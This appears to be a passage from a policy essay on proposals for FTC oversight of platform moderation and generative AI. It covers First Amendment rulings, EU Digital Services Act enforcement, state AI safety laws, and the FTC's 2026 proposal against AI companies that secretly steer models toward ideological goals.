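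X and Meta still remove spam and illegal content, so the prediction holds for the most basic moderation, but it was wrong about significant rollbacks. The rollbacks also weren't consistently followed by a commercial penalty. Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, while Meta's kept growing after its changes.

Requiring adequate procedures would have done little about Meta's decision, because Meta announced the new rules and the weaker enforcement openly. The 2022 plan would also have allowed X to drop its COVID-19 policy publicly. But X kept a written policy against hateful conduct, and it told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30 percent worldwide. If the remaining staff could not enforce that policy, the FTC would have had a case under the plan. X could then have responded by hiring reviewers or,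 more cheaply, by shortening the policy.

One version of the 2021 recommendations would have partly addressed this problem by requiring companies to put government-approved standards into their terms of service. A company could not have escaped those standards by editing its own rules. But this version carried a much greater risk under the First Amendment, since officials would have had to approve limits on lawful speech.

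### Whether procedure counts as speech

Barrett and Warnke expected platforms to sue. They thought the law ought to survive if judges saw it as consumer protection. If judges saw it as an indirect attempt to restrict expression, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law. The government usually loses under that test. Two rulings in 2024 somewhat clarified the boundary between consumer protection and restricting expression.

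In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content and required them to explain removals to users. The justices set aside both lower-court judgments because neither court had examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messaging. The majority still wrote that Facebook and YouTube engage in protected expression when they apply their content rules to their main feeds, and that a state may not interfere to correct the balance of views.

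This undermines the injury theory. If the government defends FTC oversight by saying that users see too much hate speech or political falsehood, its defense depends on the kind of content it hopes to reduce. Arguing that a company misled its customers is safer, because the First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising. Even that argument has limits, because the federal appeals court in Atlanta blocked a similar requirement in Florida's law, along with the law's other restrictions. Florida had required platforms to apply their moderation rules "in a consistent manner", which is close to holding them to their own policies. The Supreme Court sent the case back without settling the point.

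The majority pointed to *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, for judging duties to explain decisions. Courts applying that case generally uphold a requirement to disclose factual, uncontroversial information unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Atlanta court had considered explaining millions of decisions a day too great a burden. The federal appeals court in New Orleans had replied that platforms only needed to expand an appeals process they already ran. Courts might therefore uphold a duty to offer appeals for some services but not others.

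In *The Supreme Court Seemed to Punt on Social Media*, published in Just Security, Barrett argued that *Moody* left room for carefully drafted disclosure laws, and that the information disclosed could help the FTC find platforms that broke their moderation promises. He added that every federal appeals court to consider the question had applied *Zauderer*'s reasoning beyond advertising.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) limited that reasoning two months after *Moody*. A California law required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, misinformation and foreign political interference, and how often they acted on each. The court found that the reports, which the state called a transparency measure, would force companies to state opinions on divisive political subjects. It held that this was not commercial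 speech, applied strict scrutiny and ordered a preliminary injunction against those provisions. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, contrasted the decision with signs that the Supreme Court was moving toward treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial.

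The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether California could require platforms to submit their terms of service and describe how they enforce them, if the requirement did not mention particular kinds of content. Requirements like these are the core of the 2022 plan. The court also wrote that a platform's existing terms may be commercial speech. General duties to publish rules, describe enforcement and offer appeals therefore have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A duty to report how much hate speech or misinformation goes viral is much less likely to be upheld, though Barrett and Warnke most wanted those figures.

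The think tank AEI pointed out that the same court had blocked another reporting duty in August 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it stopped California from requiring platforms to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful but lawful content.

Rules requiring disclosure about ranking may be easier to defend under the First Amendment. Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, read *Moody* narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024). He thought the Court signaled protection only for curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines. Software that only predicts what a user will click on might then be unprotected. If McBrien is right, Congress has more freedom to regulate engagement algorithms than moderation systems, but the 2022 plan put its main new duty on moderation.

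### Evidence from Europe

The European Union, which is not bound by the First Amendment, has tried many of the same ideas. Barrett and Warnke cited its Digital Services Act, then still a draft, as a source of complementary ideas on transparency. The act requires large platforms to maintain ad libraries, give researchers data, assess the risks of their services, and let users report illegal content and contest removals.

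The European Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Two of the three violations, an inadequate ad library and obstruction of researchers' access to public data, involved duties that Barrett and Warnke had proposed. More than two years after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms, the legal duty to disclose had not by itself produced usable data.

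The closest parallel to procedural adequacy came a year later, on November 30, 2026, when the European Commission made Meta's promised remedies legally binding. The Commission had preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and people who contest a removal can explain their case and attach files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to comply. The act requires both the reporting tool and the complaints system, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. None of these changes required a regulator to decide whether any post should stay up, so an American version would be relatively easy to defend in court.

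The improvements may also be modest. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, called them superficial and noted that wrongful account suspensions remain a problem. Barrett and Warnke wanted the FTC to look at staffing as well, because an easier form does not ensure that a competent reviewer reads it.

Evidence on risk reports is less encouraging. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk Meta had identified in its own reports "remained largely unchanged" over the first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, and a company's assessment of itself is weaker than the independent research that Barrett and Warnke had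 in mind, but four years of reporting apparently did not solve the problem. If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue.

European regulators can also go beyond procedure. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its recommendation feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Barrett and Warnke had ruled out any comparable order in the United States, writing that the First Amendment would stop the government from making platforms change their basic strategy to alter the mix of content.

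## The 2023 extension to AI and the FTC's later use of its powers

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the center published its FTC plan. Within two months it had 100 million regular users. In *Safeguarding AI*, Barrett and Hendrix (2023) warned against repeating the mistakes of social media. Congress had begun to debate regulating that industry only in 2017, when its largest companies already had great economic and political power. Barrett and Hendrix wanted the FTC or a new agency to oversee generative AI much earlier in its growth.

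### Present harms and existential ones

Barrett and Hendrix described eight risks:

- Companies release models too early and reveal too little about how they built them, which makes every other risk harder to judge.
- Disinformation becomes cheaper to produce and more convincing.
- People with little technical skill can get help writing malicious code.
- Criminals can write scams tailored to each victim.
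- Models can leak personal information from the internet text that developers train them on.
- Models repeat the bias and hate speech in that text.
- Models "hallucinate", or make up facts and sources, which is dangerous when users want medical advice.
- News sites lose readers and advertising when search engines answer questions directly.

In May 2023 more than 350 AI executives, scientists and engineers signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Barrett and Hendrix replied that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, posed no such threat by themselves. They argued that regulating existing harms was the best way to prepare for worse ones, because the resulting rules would give governments a starting point.

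This argument works well for two of their recommendations to companies. They wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release, as drug makers do, and to work out why models behave the way they do, a problem known as interpretability. Both would help with a biased hiring tool and with a far more dangerous system. The argument is weaker for privacy law or fraud enforcement, which would teach a regulator little about controlling a system that its designers could not.

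It also assumes that the gravest dangers will come later, probably from a different technology. Barrett and Hendrix cited Calvin Newport, a Georgetown University computer scientist, who wrote that a super-intelligent system, if one emerged, would not be a large language model. But their own list included cyberattacks, and they quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, saying that a developer could build a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked the use of Anthropic's Fable 5 language model over security and safety concerns, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Within three years, then, the federal government was treating language models as a serious security risk.

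### A branch of the FTC or a new agency

Barrett and Hendrix first wanted the FTC, the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state agencies to apply existing criminal, consumer protection, privacy and antitrust laws to AI companies and to people who used AI for fraud or cyberattacks. Each case would help show companies what they could not do. FTC staff had already warned in March 2023 that Section 5 could apply to companies that release potentially harmful technology "without taking reasonable measures to prevent consumer injury".

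The FTC announced several such cases in September 2024, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC also obtained an order that year against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. Under new leadership, it set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. The FTC can therefore use existing law against AI companies, but how far it does so depends heavily on who runs the agency.

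The second recommendation was to give the federal government more authority over digital industries. In 2021, the center had given up on a separate agency because of political obstacles. Barrett and Hendrix reconsidered, writing that generative AI had led them to think "more broadly and ambitiously". They would accept either a new digital branch of the FTC or a stand-alone regulator. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution had proposed an agency for social media, search, online marketplaces, mobile apps and advertising technology, and Barrett and Hendrix would add providers of general-purpose AI systems. One regulator could then oversee all the businesses of a company such as Google or Microsoft.

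Barrett and Hendrix also wrote that this regulator could have the authority over language models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed before the Senate. Altman had proposed licenses for the most capable models. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained that a developer would notify the government when testing began, share the results, and keep monitoring the model after release. Barrett and Hendrix did not say whether their regulator would issue licenses. If it did, it would have far more power than the 2022 plan proposed for the FTC, which could not have kept a platform off the market.

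The NYU Stern Center doubted that the companies' enthusiasm for regulation would last, since Meta had publicly called for regulation for years while its lobbyists opposed specific bills. The center also expected Republican resistance, particularly before the 2024 election, and described its work as preparation for a better political moment. Its remaining recommendations to government were a disclosure law, a federal privacy law, and public funding for the computing power that university and government researchers need to study large models.

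### Section 230 and the author of a chatbot's answer

Barrett and Hendrix made no recommendation about Section 230, although it had been central to the center's 2020 plan and part of the 2022 one. The law covers only information that someone else provided, whereas a chatbot generates its own sentences. A chatbot's maker can plausibly claim immunity for quoting a Yelp review that accuses a restaurant of poor hygiene, but has a much weaker claim if the chatbot invents an outbreak of food poisoning there, because no one else wrote the accusation.

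During the February 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would go beyond what Section 230 protects. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to explicitly deny Section 230 protection to generative AI, but Congress did not pass it.

Courts ruled on other questions in two early lawsuits. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, on ordinary defamation grounds. The same month a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The company had invoked the First Amendment, but the judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

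If AI companies have no immunity for what their chatbots write, the 2020 bargain does not work for them, because Congress cannot offer to preserve that immunity in exchange for new duties. The 2022 changes to Section 230 would also be largely unnecessary. Procedural adequacy is hard to apply to chatbots because, while a social media user can appeal when a platform deletes a post, the victim of a scam that a chatbot wrote never saw the conversation and has no decision to appeal. Barrett and Hendrix restated the 2022 duty for social media without explaining what an adequate procedure would be for a chatbot.

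### Disclosure laws for AI

Disclosure carries over more easily. Barrett and Hendrix wanted Congress to make AI developers reveal:

- what their training data contains;
- how they remove harmful material from it, such as images of child sexual abuse;
- how they stop models from helping users build bombs or mount cyberattacks;
- what progress they have made on interpretability.

As in the 2022 plan, only vetted researchers would see the more sensitive parts. A requirement to describe training data is also easier to defend under the First Amendment than California's requirement to report on hate speech and misinformation, which the Ninth Circuit blocked, because companies would not have to define a contested political category.

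The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 (H.R. 8094) is the federal bill closest to this recommendation. It would have the FTC require disclosures from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products.

States have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer that fails to follow its framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

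The California law borrows nothing directly from the center, but it enforces a company's own written commitments, much as Barrett and Warnke had wanted the FTC to do with moderation rules. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain why, which makes the commitments somewhat harder to evade. However, California and New York began with catastrophic dangers, while Barrett and Hendrix wanted to begin with fraud, bias and privacy. Neither law requires developers to disclose their training data, though a separate California law, AB 2013, requires a summary of it.

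### The FTC's theory of ideological deception

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on a proposal to use Section 5 against AI companies that secretly steer their systems toward ideological goals. The commissioners approved the request 2-0. Only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers in their advertising, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. Its examples include xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude, its own chatbot, as "safe, accurate, and secure". Consumers then rely on chatbots for medical and financial advice. If a company has secretly trained its system to pursue some other goal, the FTC believes it may have misled them about something important. Because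 this is a deception claim, it avoids the problem of proving injury that weakened the 2022 plan.

The proposal has two limits. Errors that result from a model's technical shortcomings are not violations, according to Inside Privacy (2026), though a company could still face consequences for misstating how often they occur. A company may also pursue goals other than accuracy if it tells users clearly. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

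The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to correct what it regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could also break the law. Barrett and Hendrix had wanted companies to reduce bias and disclose how. They gave the example of a hiring model trained on the résumés of a business's past successful applicants, which may rank women and people of color lower if the business used to favor white men.

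Under the FTC's theory, a developer that corrected those rankings without disclosing it might be deceiving an employer who had asked for the best applicants. But the uncorrected rankings partly reflect whom the business used to prefer, which may be a poor guide to who would do the job well, so the correction could make the answer more accurate. The FTC would have to decide what counts as an accurate ranking before it could decide whether the developer had distorted anything.

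Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) made a general version of this objection in a joint comment. Developers choose a model's training data, and people then rate its answers to train it to favor some over others. No useful chatbot exists before those choices, so the FTC has no neutral version to compare the finished product with.

### Colorado's law

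The proposal also concerns state regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". His order singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavoring people. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before the FTC published its proposal. The FTC still wrote that the new version, which takes effect in January 2027, "poses many of the same concerns", because AI companies could be liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways. A company might alter its model's answers to avoid that liability. The FTC says that obeying state law would not be a defense against a deception charge, and that federal law overrides Colorado's where the two conflict.

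Section 5 does not expressly override state law, and every state has consumer protection laws. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, an article in Tech Policy Press, which Hendrix edits, concludes that the FTC must therefore show a direct conflict, meaning that a company cannot obey both laws. The FTC's own disclosure rule makes this difficult to show, because a company could satisfy both laws by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado's and telling users that it had done so. The FTC might instead argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of the federal law, according to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. No court had ruled on the FTC's theory when the agency published its proposal.

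### Objections from several political sides

Few critics object to holding AI companies to their claims. State Attorneys General (2026), in a comment that accuses the FTC of errors in reasoning and law, agree that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the companies may be legally accountable for those statements. The dispute is over which statements count as promises. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that phrases such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Sayyed also objects that the FTC combined different companies' slogans into one implied promise by the whole industry. The Cato Institute adds that the FTC relied on precedents about specific claims it could check, such as a promise of no hidden fees.

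This criticism is persuasive because a court has little to measure in "truth-seeking", whereas a developer's statement that it had removed all medical records from its training data would be either true or false.

Other objections concern political bias. In their joint comment, Public Knowledge and its partners trace the proposal to a July 2025 executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy, which lists "critical race theory" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it opposes. The government may generally choose what it buys, but the three groups argue that using Section 5 to impose similar preferences on products sold to everyone would be viewpoint discrimination. They warn that a later commission could apply the same power to answers about climate science or vaccine safety.

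The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that Colorado's law threatens free speech, but it reaches nearly the same conclusion about the proposal. It asks whether the FTC could also have punished Fox News for not living up to its old motto, "Fair & Balanced". It also suggests that Anthropic might have broken the proposed policy when it re-released Fable 5 with safeguards that send some requests to less capable models. That example is weaker because a company can avoid the charge by telling users about the switch.

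The FTC's best defense is that it would not forbid any viewpoint. A developer could build an openly progressive or conservative chatbot as long as users knew its leaning. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that it is acting only against misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Barrett and Warnke had hoped courts would accept a similar argument for their own plan. The FTC's examples weaken the argument in its case, because they mostly involve efforts to correct discrimination or promote "equity".

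The document was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 31, 2026. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, and the FTC would have to prove deception in each case.

### Presidential control and the center's safeguard

Two days before the FTC released its proposal, the Supreme Court ended the main legal protection for the agency's independence, a rule in the FTC Act that allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these grounds. The administration told her that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

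In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6-3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the restriction on removing FTC commissioners and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it as constitutional, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). The president can now fire commissioners for disagreeing with him.

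Trump had ordered the AI proposal six months before the ruling, but the ruling makes such orders much harder for commissioners to refuse. It also weakens the case for a separate regulator, which the center had considered in both 2020 and 2023. Congress could still reserve seats for both parties, but the president could probably remove members who opposed him. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, as the National Constitution Center reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, but a consumer protection agency resembles the FTC far more than a central bank. Brill's 2020 warning about partisanship therefore applies to both the agency the center preferred and the one it later chose.

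In 2022, Barrett and Warnke responded to the fear of political abuse by saying that possible misuse could not settle whether the FTC should have the power. That is reasonable as a general principle, since the same fear would rule out almost any regulator. But their plan relied on a safeguard that barred the FTC from involvement in moderation rules and decisions about posts.

That ban would not have stopped the 2026 proposal as written, because a chatbot's answer is not a post on a platform. Barrett and Hendrix repeated the principle for social media but did not draft a version for AI. Even if Congress had extended the ban to AI output, the FTC could have said it was only enforcing the companies' own promises, which is how the center had described its plan.

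An extended ban might have blocked some enforcement cases. To punish the developer of the hiring model, the FTC would have to decide which ranking was accurate, and a court could call that a forbidden decision about content. But if an internal memo told engineers to make answers favor one party, the FTC could prove the secret goal without judging any particular answer. The ban would do least against informal pressure, because a company might change its model to avoid an investigation, leaving no case for a judge to review.

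The FTC has also used this approach outside AI. In February 2026 it warned Apple that the selection of articles in Apple News might deceive users, according to the Cato Institute. Choosing articles is much closer to content moderation, so the center's proposed ban would have been more likely to stop that warning.

Congress could offer stronger protection by allowing the FTC to act only when a company breaks a specific, published commitment. Under that rule, the FTC could still have pursued a platform that promised to review reports of hate speech and then ignored them, but it could not have used advertising slogans to impose an industry-wide duty. But as with the 2022 plan, companies would have another reason to promise less.
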